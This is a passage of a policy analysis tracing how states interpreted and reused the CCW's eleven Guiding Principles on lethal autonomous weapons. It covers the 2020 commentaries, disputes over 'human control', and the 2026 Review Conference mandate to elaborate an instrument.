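In a request quoted in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' own commentary, Kārkliņš invited papers on the "operationalization of the guiding principles at the national level". This suited governments that thought existing law was sufficient, because they could describe their weapons reviews, training and command procedures. Governments that wanted a treaty had to argue that national measures were not enough. The papers became more important when the pandemic stopped the June session. States and NGOs then had until 1 August to submit them, according to Reaching Critical Will's *2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*.

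Published counts of the replies differ. In the SIPRI yearbook's account of the GGE's work in 2020, Laura Bruun counts 23 commentaries and working papers from 26 states, the Non-Aligned Movement and civil society. Human Rights Watch (2021) lists 28 states that wrote individually, a paper from the Non-Aligned Movement and a joint commentary by nine states. Six of those nine did not write individually, so 34 states, just over a quarter of the Convention's 125 parties, wrote or joined at least one paper, not counting the Movement's members. Late arrivals may explain part of the difference. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* dates the Italian and Israeli commentaries to 31 August and the American one to 1 September.

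All five permanent members of the Security Council replied. India and Pakistan, which spoke at the September session, sent no commentaries of their own.

### The commonalities paper

Kārkliņš then drew up a paper on what the commentaries had in common. By the time it appeared in September, Gjorgjinski had replaced him as chair, and Kārkliņš presented it to the group on 23 September as a former chair. Bruun lists six points on which he found agreement:

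- IHL applies to LAWS and regulates their use.
- The principles apply to a weapon's entire life cycle.
- States need to do more work on the type and extent of "human involvement or control" necessary for compliance with the law.
- National measures are necessary to make sure that armed forces can use LAWS lawfully.
- Weapons reviews must pay particular attention to the unique characteristics of these technologies.
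- The CCW remains the appropriate framework.

Most of this was already in the principles. The exception was the third point, which put "control" into a list of agreed points, though as an alternative to "involvement" and as an open question. This made control more prominent than in the group's 2019 report. But as in Gill's summaries, the "or" allowed states that preferred "involvement" to accept the sentence.

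According to Bruun, who draws on the paper and the September debate, states also agreed that human control depends heavily on context, that governments can implement it through various national steps, and that it is a process across the life cycle rather than a single action. They also agreed that it is a means of complying with IHL and not an end in itself, as the United States had argued in August 2018. The distinction matters because a state could then argue that it no longer needed an operator who can intervene if thorough testing secured compliance equally well.

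The paper did not go quite that far. Human Rights Watch, speaking for the Campaign on 24 September, cited a fuller version of the third point, in which the further work should also "respond to ethical concerns". Proof that a machine obeys IHL would not satisfy a state that objects on ethical grounds to machines selecting people as targets.

In their commentaries, states also disagreed about whether the principles were ready to be implemented nationally. Finland and France thought they were, while the Non-Aligned Movement wanted further work first.

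### The United States: responsibility and intent

The American commentary goes through the principles one by one and, under most of them, proposes conclusions for the GGE to adopt. The United States calls the principles both a foundation for future work and "a cohesive framework". The GGE's mandate was to develop aspects of a framework, and if the principles already formed one, the group only had to add detail to it.

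The United States reads principle (b) as a reference to existing law on the responsibility of states and individuals. It adds that an individual's responsibilities may depend on that person's role and authority to make the necessary decisions. On this reading, (b) requires that the usual rules continue to apply to whoever made the decisions, but it does not require any particular link between a person and each target.

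The United States read principle (c) more inventively. The principle does not mention intention, but the US commentary proposes that weapons should "effectuate the intent of commanders and operators to comply with IHL". They would do this through testing, training and clear interfaces, so most of the human-machine interaction would take place before launch. The United States also wanted the group to conclude that forces may lawfully use a weapon that selects targets its operator did not expressly intend to strike. In doing so, the GGE would have endorsed the third use of autonomy in the American paper of March 2019, the use that most troubled supporters of human control.

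The commentary does propose some constraints. Whether a commander may rely on a machine's assessment that something is a military objective depends on how often the machine mistakes civilian objects for targets, how much weight the commander gives to other information, and how urgent the decision is. The United States also recommends legal review of modified weapons and of significantly different uses of existing ones. This review would cover the software update in the earlier example, which principle (e) might not cover.

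The phrase "human control" does not appear in the commentary. The United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a September statement on policy options, describes one of the main challenges as how to use these technologies for humanitarian and security benefits. It cites principle (h), which the United States had sponsored.

### Russia: control in whatever form a state chooses

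Russia sent a commentary but did not attend the September session. It set out its position again a year later in *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts*, a working paper dated 27 September 2021.

Russia's position on responsibility is more specific than principle (b), which does not identify an official responsible for a weapon's use. Russia holds that states and individuals, including developers and producers, bear responsibility at every stage of the life cycle. It places responsibility for use on the official who assigns the weapon its tasks and orders its use, and says that this official should have adequate knowledge of how the weapon works.

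On human-machine interaction, Russia declares itself "committed to the need to maintain human control", although it had tried to delete "human control" from the 2019 report. It adds that each state should choose the forms and methods of control, and that directly operating the machine is not the only effective method. With these qualifications, the term commits a government to very little.

Russia still rejected the phrases "meaningful human control" and "form and degree of human involvement". It considered both generally irrelevant to the law and likely to politicise the talks. The second phrase is very close to Kārkliņš's third commonality, so Russia was objecting to the question that other states had agreed to work on. It is also close to the "quality and extent of human-machine interaction" in principle (c), which Russia had accepted in 2019. Russia's position is consistent only if principle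 (c) lets each state determine the quality and extent alone. The text permits that reading because it does not specify who decides.

The paper acknowledges that limits on tasks, targets, duration and area could make weapons more predictable and so promote compliance with IHL. It also claims that autonomy can reduce harm caused by operators' errors, mental state and "ethical, religious or moral values". Supporters of human control, however, wanted a person involved partly because people have such values.

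Russia regarded existing law as sufficient. It opposed a treaty and a moratorium, and thought it premature even to discuss negotiating rules of conduct.

### France and the nine-state group: conditions for control

France also opposed starting treaty negotiations, but it proposed more demanding requirements for human-machine interaction than Russia or the United States did. In September 2020 its delegation referred to human control and listed six measures to ensure human-machine interaction. According to Human Rights Watch, one was to maintain sufficient communication links throughout a weapon's deployment. If France applied this to every weapon that selects its own targets, the artillery munition presented to the GGE in 2018 would not meet the requirement, because nobody can contact its submunitions after release. But France may not have counted it as a LAWS. France was also content for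 states to put the principles into practice nationally, so its six measures would not have bound other governments.

The joint commentary came from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Germany, Ireland, Luxembourg, Mexico and New Zealand. It went furthest towards turning principle (c) into something an outsider could check. Ireland, which presented parts of it in September, wanted "objectively evaluated criteria" for conformity with the law. One criterion was whether people can supervise the weapon, stop it from redefining its mission without human approval, and interrupt or deactivate its autonomous functions. Another was whether limits on area and time ensure that decisions made during planning, including legal assessments, are still valid when the weapon strikes.

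On this approach, planning counts only if its assumptions remain valid during the attack, a condition that is not in principle (c). Both releases of the loitering weapon in the earlier example would have trouble meeting the first criterion, since nobody can recall the weapon. The three-day release would also fail the second, because no planner could foresee everything that might happen across a thousand square kilometres in that time.

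Ireland and Colombia also described human control as a means of ensuring accountability, which connects principles (b) and (c) in a way that the American commentary does not. If accountability depends on control, a state cannot satisfy (b) just by naming an officer in advance.

The nine states did not all want the same outcome. Austria wanted treaty negotiations to start early, while Germany had promoted a political declaration. They could write a joint paper because they agreed on much of what human control should involve and left the legal form for later. According to Minor (2020), who reviewed the commentaries for the NGO Article 36 in *'Autonomous' Weapons*, they did acknowledge the value of combining prohibitions with positive obligations.

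### Cuba: limits on the machine's decisions

Cuba, which had called the CCW the ideal forum for negotiating a ban, objected in its commentary to machines carrying out life-and-death decisions. This objection goes beyond principle (b), because an officer's decision to launch a weapon can satisfy that principle even if software then determines who dies.

In September, Cuba proposed a sliding scale, with stricter rules for more autonomous and more lethal weapons. Principle (c) already makes a weapon's "characteristics and capabilities" relevant to how much human-machine interaction it needs, but does not specify how they should affect that amount. Cuba's scale would settle this in binding rules instead of leaving it to the army that owns the weapon.

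By 2020, many advocates of a ban were also asking for a sliding scale of rules for weapons that were not banned. The Non-Aligned Movement's paper likewise called for "prohibitions and regulations", so that a treaty could forbid some weapons and restrict the others.

The table summarises the five positions. The Russian entries come from the 2021 paper.

| State or group | Reading of the human role | What should follow the principles |
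|---|---|---|
| United States | Existing rules of responsibility; weapons that carry out commanders' intent to obey IHL | Agreed conclusions and good practices, but no treaty |
| Russia | A responsible official; human control in forms that each state chooses | Analysis of existing law |
| France | Human control, supported by six measures | Implementation at national level |
| Nine-state group | Control that permits intervention and keeps legal assessments valid | A structure of prohibitions and positive obligations |
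| Cuba | No life-and-death decisions by machines; stricter rules for greater autonomy | A binding treaty |

States' interpretations overlapped most on practical limits. Russia, France and the nine states all saw some value in restricting where or for how long a weapon operates, and Minor found such limits in at least 14 commentaries. States mostly disagreed about whether they should be obliged to one another to apply them.

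### How many states used the term "human control"?

In *Statement on Commonalities*, a speech to the GGE for Human Rights Watch on 23 September, Bonnie Docherty said that "at least three-quarters" of states had focused on human control. The speech covered the commentaries and the debate up to that day. The organisation's 2021 report gives a lower figure for the whole session. At least 30 of the 46 states that spoke (65%) used the term, and at least 16 of them referred to "meaningful human control". The later figure is better because the report names every state it counts.

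Neither figure covers the commentaries alone, but comparing the two lists in the 2021 report gives a rough check. Of the 34 states that signed a written submission, 21 (62%) used "human control" when they spoke in September. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because Luxembourg is not among the 21 but signed the joint commentary, which discusses the degree of human control, and Russia was absent in September but used the term in 2021. This supports the finding that most states used the expression, which is missing from the principles.

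France is the only permanent member of the Security Council on the list of 30. According to Bruun, Britain and the United States preferred "human-machine teaming". Britain had used "human control" in the title of its August 2018 paper, but it called its November 2020 submission "The human role in autonomous warfare".

A state could also use the term without supporting a rule. Human Rights Watch counted a state under "meaningful human control" if it mentioned the phrase as one that "they or others embraced", so a state could be counted for describing someone else's view. India and Japan are among those 16 states, and France and the Netherlands are among the 30, but all four argued against starting treaty negotiations.

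Delegations also disagreed on what people should control. Mexico and Sweden spoke of control over the use of force, while most of those that addressed the question spoke of control over weapons systems. Control over the use of force could also cover policing, and cases in which several machines each contribute part of a targeting decision. Control over weapons systems fits the CCW better, because the Convention regulates weapons.

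Only 56 of the 125 CCW parties took part in September, fewer than the 63 needed for a majority. A count of individual speakers therefore cannot establish Human Rights Watch's claim that its report shows a majority of parties agreeing on the need for a treaty. The claim may be true if one includes states represented by the Non-Aligned Movement or the Arab Group.

The report's statement that at least 13 states objected to using autonomous weapons against people has a similar problem. Elsewhere the report describes the same states, including France, as concerned about delegating life-and-death decisions. A government can share that concern and still accept a weapon that attacks soldiers within limits a commander has set.

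### "Not an end in themselves"

Campaigners worried that an exercise in implementing the principles would make them the outcome of the talks. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots answered Kārkliņš in May 2020 that the principles "were never supposed to be an end in themselves" and were not meant to structure the GGE's work. Most of its commentary outlines a treaty. The campaign urged states to use their own commentaries to identify what determines the necessary quality and extent of human control, and to name the legal framework they preferred.

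Some governments took the same view in September. Algeria also said that the principles were "not an end in themselves" and needed a legal foundation. Sri Lanka thought they were neither intended nor sufficient to regulate such complex systems. On 24 September, Human Rights Watch, speaking for the Campaign, said that the principles could not fulfil the GGE's mandate. It also thought that compiling existing law or best practice was premature, and said that treaty supporters should find another forum if the Review Conference could not launch negotiations.

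The campaigners were right about the text, since the parties had expressly left the outcome of later talks open. But their position was closer to their opponents' than they implied, since the United States also called the principles a foundation for future work. The two sides disagreed about what that work should produce. Docherty conceded that the exercise had been useful because it had led to more substantive discussions.

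A stronger claim came from two expert discussions on 4 and 9 September. According to Friedrich Ebert Stiftung's *Moving Beyond the 11 Guiding Principles to a Multilateral Instrument* (2020), a "significant majority" thought that interpreting principles (b), (c) and (d) in good faith required progress towards negotiating a treaty that would oblige states to maintain meaningful human control over individual attacks.

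This is hard to derive from the principles. Good faith may oblige a state to take them seriously, but an open outcome could mean no treaty. A state can also satisfy principle (c) by complying with existing law. The group was small and not representative of the GGE. Its 13 listed participants included two German officials, a Chilean diplomat and several people from organisations that favoured a ban. Even they disagreed about the precise meaning, scope and value of the principles.

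Other proposals did not depend on finding a treaty obligation in the principles. A study of limits on autonomy that Boulanin and others wrote with the ICRC (SIPRI, 2020) examined human control from legal, ethical and operational perspectives. It organised the practical requirements around who uses the weapon, what it affects, and when and how people exercise control. *LAWS and human control*, a Brazilian working paper of August 2020, proposed working definitions, and a second Brazilian paper set out a roadmap for putting the principles into practice. Both are in *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2020), published by FUNAG, a Brazilian foreign-policy foundation.

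Minor drew on the commentaries to outline a treaty. Its prohibitions and duties would resemble those in the Campaign's proposed treaty, and would apply to any weapon that, once activated, matches sensor data to a stored target profile before applying force. Minor found support for parts of this outline in many of the commentaries, but warned that the governments concerned did not necessarily endorse all of it.

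At least 14 commentaries suggested technical features such as recall, supervision or self-destruction. Minor argues in a review that self-destruction is not itself a principle of control but one way to enforce a limit on how long a weapon operates. The loitering weapon, for example, destroys itself at the end of either release, after ten minutes in one case and three days in the other. If states settle the limit before choosing how to enforce it, they can apply it to later technology too.

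### Why the 2021 talks produced no substantive report

A dispute about procedure held up the GGE for much of the following winter. France, the United States and most others had favoured online or hybrid meetings during the pandemic. Pakistan, Russia, South Africa and Venezuela objected because of unequal access to technology and time differences, and Russia wanted to wait until everyone could meet in person. After the September session, Russia insisted that the session had "no official status". Russia's position contributed to the postponement of the annual meeting in November, and the parties agreed on dates and office holders for 2021 only in April, by written procedure.

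Also in April, Gjorgjinski issued a summary of the 2020 discussions in his own name. According to Human Rights Watch, he said it was widely held that IHL requires some form of human control, involvement or judgement when armed forces use weapons. He also wrote that the use of force must reflect "human agency and human intention". Delegations had rejected "human agency" as unfamiliar in 2018, and the United States had emphasised intention. The summary thus included language that suited each camp, without choosing between their terms.

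Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* (2021) lists elements that Gjorgjinski thought might become consensus recommendations. Under one, states "shall ensure" that an operator or commander exercises judgement over the operational context, including through constraints on the weapon and its use. This is stronger than principle (c) because it specifies who must act and replaces "should" with "shall". The word "judgement" made it easier for the United States to accept. Another element would let people exercise responsibility "in various ways" across the weapon's life cycle, as the group had agreed in 2019. A government could cite this second element to argue that design and testing were enough, but the first would require someone to consider the circumstances of use.

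Ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve of Belgium took over as chair for 2021. From 28 June to 2 July, he held informal online consultations on new written proposals, some of which set out more detailed plans for a treaty. The GGE then met for 20 days between August and December. According to Digital Watch's summary, its report contains no agreed conclusions or recommendations because delegations could not reach consensus on how to reflect their deliberations. They were still considering the same four options as in 2018.

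The difficulty of the task explains this outcome better than a shortage of time. The group had nearly three times as many days in 2021 as in 2019, when it did adopt a report, but its mandate now called for recommendations on a framework instead of one more general principle. In its September paper, Russia opposed even discussions on negotiating rules of conduct, while supporters of a treaty wanted the Review Conference to open negotiations. Any recommendation specific enough to satisfy one side was likely to be unacceptable to the other.

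Campaigners usually blame a small group of heavily armed states. An article in the journal Ethik und Militär argues that these states have used the consensus rule to dilute the group's reports and block progress. This explains well why earlier texts were weak. It is a less complete explanation for 2021, when there was no substantive text, because supporters of new rules could also refuse a report they considered too thin. Digital Watch does not identify the states whose objections were decisive.

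Pecsteen annexed a chair's summary to the procedural report, as Gill had done with the substantive report of 2018. The summary covers state responsibility, human accountability, human-machine interaction and risk mitigation, among other subjects, but like the earlier summaries it did not bind the delegations. The report's only statement on the principles is that states "may" further develop and elaborate them, which the parties had already permitted the group to do in November 2019.

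### What the Sixth Review Conference took from the principles

The Sixth Review Conference met in Geneva on 13–17 December 2021, five days after the GGE's last session ended. According to UNODA, the parties reaffirmed principle (a), on the application of IHL to LAWS, almost word for word.

They also affirmed that no one may use a lethal autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, is of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, or is otherwise incapable of use in accordance with IHL. This rule came from a conclusion in the GGE's 2019 report, not from the eleven principles. The annual meeting that year had only taken note of the conclusion, so the Review Conference raised its status. But the rule forbids only what IHL already forbids, and it sets no requirement for the person using the weapon.

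UNODA's short account of the affirmations does not mention human responsibility or human-machine interaction, the subjects of principles (b) and (c). The parties repeated the least disputed principle, but two years of work on (b) and (c) had not produced an agreed standard to add to it.

The parties also did not open the treaty negotiations that Human Rights Watch had urged. The GGE's new mandate was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The parties scheduled ten days of GGE meetings for this work in 2022, half as many as in 2021 (CCW Group of Governmental Experts, 2022).

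## How the principles have been used since 2022

Since 2022 the GGE has reused much of the Guiding Principles' content, usually without naming them. Its later drafts repeat the ideas in (b), (d) and (e), sometimes almost word for word, and replace the "human-machine interaction" of (c) with human judgement and control. When 26 states commented on the group's latest report at a September 2026 preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, only India mentioned the eleven principles.

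### The reports of 2022 and 2023

Ambassador Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil chaired the group in both years. The group's first report from this period, *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), does not mention the principles. The group reaffirmed what the Review Conferences of 2016 and 2021 had agreed on autonomous weapons, but left out the 2019 annual meeting, which had endorsed the principles. It kept one idea from the principles' opening paragraph, that "relevant ethical perspectives" should guide its work alongside international law.

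The closest passage to principle (b) is a paragraph on responsibility. A state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits, including any that involve these weapons, and the humans who plan and conduct attacks must comply with IHL. This is more specific than (b), which does not identify the responsible humans. But the sentence on states repeats a general rule of international law and, unlike (b), applies only after a state has broken an obligation. It would have no effect if the loitering weapon in the earlier example hit a civilian lorry by mistake after a lawful launch.

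The 2022 report lists five policy options, one more than in 2018. The new one "prohibits and regulates on the basis of IHL". States' proposals that year were still far apart. Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted "Principles and Good Practices", while eleven other states, including Argentina, the Philippines and Nigeria, submitted a "Draft Protocol VI".

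In 2023 the first six changed their format and submitted draft articles on "prohibitions and other regulatory measures", again based on IHL. By 2025 Czechia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had joined them, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The draft articles were a real shift for Australia, South Korea and the United States, which had opposed any new measure in August 2018, although articles based on IHL may do little more than spell out existing duties.

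More of the principles reappear, again without being named, in a May 2023 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2023 session of the Group of Governmental Experts*. States could still amend the draft before the session ended on 19 May, so it is evidence of what the drafters borrowed, but not of what every state accepted.

Under (c), human-machine interaction "should ensure" that the use of a weapon complies with the law. The 2023 draft changes "should" to "must", but it requires only that the interaction "must be consistent with" the law, not that it ensure the weapon's use complies. The draft's next paragraph goes further than (c) by requiring that those responsible for using a weapon be able, where feasible, to interrupt, disable or otherwise control it, as necessary to comply with IHL.

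The draft also changed the test for weapons reviews. Principle (e) requires a state to determine whether the law would prohibit a weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The draft required reviewers to assess whether the weapon is "capable of being used" lawfully. A weapon that is lawful at sea but unlawful over a city would pass that test, whereas a reviewer applying (e) would have to record that its use over a city would be unlawful. But the draft also required reviewers to consider technical performance, intended use and types of target, none of which (e) mentions.

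### "Control" in the draft text of December 2025

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft dated 18 December, brings back the word "control". It provides that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure compliance with international law. Principle (c) had the same purpose but left the means open. The draft lists some: limits on targets, duration, area and the number of engagements, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects, and a way to deactivate the weapon or have it destroy itself. The three-day release in the earlier example would satisfy the provision on self-destruction but probably not the one on anticipating effects. The draft does not mention the principles or use the phrase "human-machine interaction". The group's agreement on the draft was provisional, because no part would be final until the whole was.

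The table compares how the three texts treat the subjects of (b), (c) and (e).

| Principle | Report of 2022 | Draft report of May 2023 | Draft text of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (b) Human responsibility | States answer for wrongful acts; humans who plan and conduct attacks must comply with IHL | Weapon design, training and procedures that allow responsibility to be attributed | States, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible and accountable, because neither duty can pass to machines |
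| (c) Human-machine interaction | No equivalent | Interaction consistent with the law; ability to interrupt the weapon where feasible | Context-appropriate human judgement and control, with a list of measures |
| (e) Weapons reviews | No equivalent | Review of whether the weapon can be used lawfully | Review as in (e), and again after modifications with a significant impact |

The December draft's version of (b) is the clearest example of a later text reusing a principle. It keeps the reasoning that responsibility cannot pass to machines and the reference to the entire life cycle, and it adds who is responsible. The draft's version of (e) would also have covered the software update that enables a radar-hunting weapon to recognise lorries. But the draft lists legal reviews among the things that states "should" do, whereas (e) uses "must".

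The group left the provision on modified weapons out of its final report, which it adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of the preparatory meeting a few days later, records France and Ireland regretting the omission. The United States said the group had needed more time to agree when and how to review modified systems. On this point the group had agreed on more in 2018, when it wrote that states must review any modification that significantly changes a weapon's use.

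### What control meant to those who accepted it

The final report refers to "control and human judgment", in that order. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, records that delegations argued at length over the order three days before the report was adopted. Israel welcomed the change because it thought that "human judgment and control", read as a single concept, suggested continuing human control over a weapon in operation. Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" before it could mean a machine's control over itself.

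The proposed text partly addressed Pakistan's concern by specifying that human beings exercise control "directly or indirectly". Sri Lanka considered "indirectly" a loophole because it could allow planning before a mission to replace supervision during it. States had already disagreed about this issue in principle (c), which lets people interact with a weapon at any stage of its life cycle. Belgium reminded the group that even "human judgment and control" had been a compromise for states whose initial position was "meaningful human control".

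The same draft restored most of the second sentence of (c), under which the operational context and the characteristics of the weapon system "as a whole" help determine how much human involvement is necessary. Israel wanted these factors to include measures taken before use. Sri Lanka warned that armed forces could invoke the operational context to lower the threshold for control. The ICRC wanted every measure on the accompanying list to be mandatory, pointing out that the list set no maximum area or duration and so already allowed for differences between weapons. Australia, Canada and Israel regarded the measures as examples to use where circumstances required.

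The United States, which had reportedly opposed every reference to human control in August 2019, praised the final paragraphs on "control and human judgment" as "critical advances in our collective thinking". The change is smaller than it sounds, because the final wording ties control to compliance with IHL, as the United States had always wanted, and permits indirect control. Still, a government can no longer argue that the word "control" has no place in an agreed text on these weapons.

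### What principles of this kind add to binding law

Liivoja (2025), in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, compares the GGE's principles with six other sets of guidance: those of the United States, the United Kingdom, Singapore and NATO, and two declarations, each supported by about 60 states. None of them is legally binding. Liivoja asks whether they repeat the law, help to interpret it or go beyond it.

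The principles mostly repeat existing law on responsibility. States that have joined the Geneva Conventions must already search for and try people accused of grave breaches, and must suppress other violations by means that include administrative inquiries. The principle that humans remain responsible is a useful reminder of these duties, but it does not explain how to apply them. Liivoja warns that it can even oversimplify the law, since criminal responsibility depends on detailed tests and command responsibility has its own.

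Principle (g), on risk mitigation, goes furthest beyond existing law. IHL generally sets prohibitions and thresholds. It requires feasible precautions to minimise incidental harm to civilians in an attack, but has no general duty to reduce every undesirable consequence of a weapon. For example, IHL does not protect soldiers from friendly fire, whereas principle (g) is broad enough to make an army consider that risk during design and testing.

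Human involvement is the hardest case. Liivoja credits the principles with dispelling the idea that everything depends on a person pulling a trigger in real time, but doubts that they clarify much else. The strongest rule that fits all AI systems may be that people must exercise whatever control and judgement they need to meet their legal obligations. If so, the consensus rule does not fully explain why principle (c) is vague. But the GGE only had to cover weapons that select their own targets, and the December 2025 draft lists practical measures for these without specifying numbers.

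Lists of principles also mix legal duties, steps needed to fulfil those duties, and sensible practice. For instance, keeping a record of how a system reached its output may not be a legal duty, but it would help investigators after an accident. A reader of the eleven principles cannot easily tell that (e) rests on a treaty while (f) is largely prudent advice. Liivoja therefore recommends that any new instrument explain how each principle relates to existing law. The terminology also needs work, because the eleven principles use seven different descriptions of the weapons or technologies they cover, one of which the paper criticises as bad English.

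Most of the other sets call for systems to be reliable and for people to be able to understand or trace how they work, and the American and NATO sets require an ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves unexpectedly. The GGE's eleven principles require none of this. In September 2026, Brazil and Ireland complained that reliability, predictability and traceability were also missing from the group's new report, although earlier drafts had included them. Some governments thus have stricter national standards than the group could agree on in Geneva.

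### Proof that the law suffices, or a floor for a treaty

Israel told the GGE on 1 September 2026 that existing IHL fully applies to autonomous weapons and is sufficient to regulate them. A week later Russia said that the law fully applies, that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions, and that the weapons could reduce harm. Neither statement cited the principles, but both arguments start from the content of principle (a), and Russia's also uses that of (h). Principle (a) supports the claim that the law applies, but not the claim that it is sufficient.

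The United States used the 2019 report differently, as a source of wording that every state had already accepted. It cited the report's conclusion that people must apply distinction, proportionality and precautions through a responsible chain of command, and its call to consider the risk of civilian casualties. It also proposed a measure that repeated a phrase from principle (d), "a responsible chain of human command and control". This tactic is effective under the consensus rule because a state that rejects the wording has to explain why it accepted it before. It also favours the ideas that states agreed on in 2019.

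India gave the principles the most prominent role. At the September preparatory meeting it said the newly agreed elements "build upon and concretize" the eleven principles. It wanted a forum where states could discuss how they implement both at home, much as the chair had asked them to do in 2020. India also warned against stigmatising the technology or impeding its peaceful use, which recalls principle (j). In India's reading, the principles are a permanent part of the rules, and states gradually add detail to them. India did not ask for treaty negotiations and wanted the group to have enough time to continue deliberating.

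Treaty supporters also wanted to build on agreed text, but by 2026 they relied on the new elements more than on the principles. A joint working paper published by the CCW (2025) described the draft text as a "sufficient basis for negotiations". Ireland called the final elements an "agreed minimal basis", while Austria said they should serve as the basis for a negotiating mandate. The elements suit this purpose better than the principles because they include a description of the weapons and a structure of prohibitions and restrictions. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the coalition formerly called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. These included 66 parties to the Convention, just over half of the 128 counted by Japan. A majority is not enough for a decision under the consensus rule, but campaigners could not show one so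 clearly in 2020.

Singapore replied that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states best able to build these weapons stayed out. The United States wanted more work on how IHL applies, in expert subgroups if necessary, before or during the drafting of any instrument. Norway answered that negotiators could settle the remaining questions themselves and call in specialists as needed, as CCW states had done when negotiating the protocol on explosive remnants of war in the early 2000s. That precedent weakens the case for finishing the technical discussion first.

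NGOs and the ICRC objected to the continued repetition of general rules. The International Humanitarian Law Youth Initiative, an observer at the meeting, urged states to "move beyond reaffirming general principles". The ICRC welcomed the statement that accountability cannot be transferred to a machine, an idea from principle (b), but called the lack of specific operational guidance a missed opportunity. It insisted that the group's mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done" and that negotiations were the only sensible next step. Most of these complaints concerned the length of the talks rather than the eleven principles. They were persuasive about the parts of the report that repeat established law, but less so about the paragraphs on control, where the group had agreed on something it could not accept in 2019.

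Principle (k), which suggests keeping the subject in the CCW, still had supporters on all sides. Russia, which opposed new restrictions, and South Africa, which wanted a negotiating mandate, both argued against moving it elsewhere. The UN General Assembly nevertheless took a growing interest. In resolution 80/57 it called on the parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a further resolution (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

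### The Seventh Review Conference

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the elements. According to a United Nations transcript, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, who had chaired the GGE since 2024, had considered annexing them to the report, "similar to the approach taken with the 2019 guiding principles", but they went into the report's conclusions instead. The group recommended that the conference endorse them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", the same reservation that the parties had attached to the principles.

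There were two proposals for a mandate by late October. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending with a draft protocol. Their text would have built on the group's conclusions and recommendations, in particular the set of elements (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the subject, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, also leading to a "draft protocol".

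Neither proposal was adopted intact. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday and later refused to accept the word "negotiate". On Saturday 21 November, a day late, the parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A Reuters story in The News International, *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), reports that around 100 countries had backed binding rules on a short timetable and that Russia, the United States and Israel had opposed them.

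The table sets the new task beside earlier ones. The wording for 2023 comes from the CCW (2025).

| Decided | Task of the GGE | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | "Clarification, consideration and development of aspects" of a normative and operational framework | Open |
| December 2021 | "Consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" | Open |
| November 2023 | Agree by consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument" | Expressly left open |
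| November 2026 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Open; adoption as a binding protocol possible at a later meeting |

The new task is more definite than the one in 2019, when the group had to develop only "aspects" of an undefined framework. The parties first put the word "instrument", meaning a text that states can adopt, into a mandate in 2023, but did not ask for a complete one until 2026.

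The legal force of any instrument produced under the new mandate is as uncertain as it was in 2019, because a political declaration would also count as an instrument. The mandate's central phrase does not mention the Guiding Principles, but they show that the same procedure can produce a text that all parties accept without being legally bound by it.

The effect of losing the word "negotiate" from the mandate depends on how states use the time. Delegations that argue over an instrument line by line are negotiating it, even if the mandate doesn't use that word. But a government that wants to slow the talks can now point out that it never agreed to negotiate, just as a government that resisted human control after 2019 could point out that it had agreed only to "interaction".

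The first reactions differed mainly according to what people had hoped for. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP story, presents the decision as an opening. A diplomat from a country that supported new laws told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Løvold reports that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called it an "empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years, and blamed the consensus rule. Tegmark may prove too pessimistic about the text, because the elements give its drafters much more to work with than they had in 2019. His objection to the consensus rule is harder to answer, because a state that opposes binding rules can block the instrument while the group is writing it, or refuse to adopt the finished text as a protocol.
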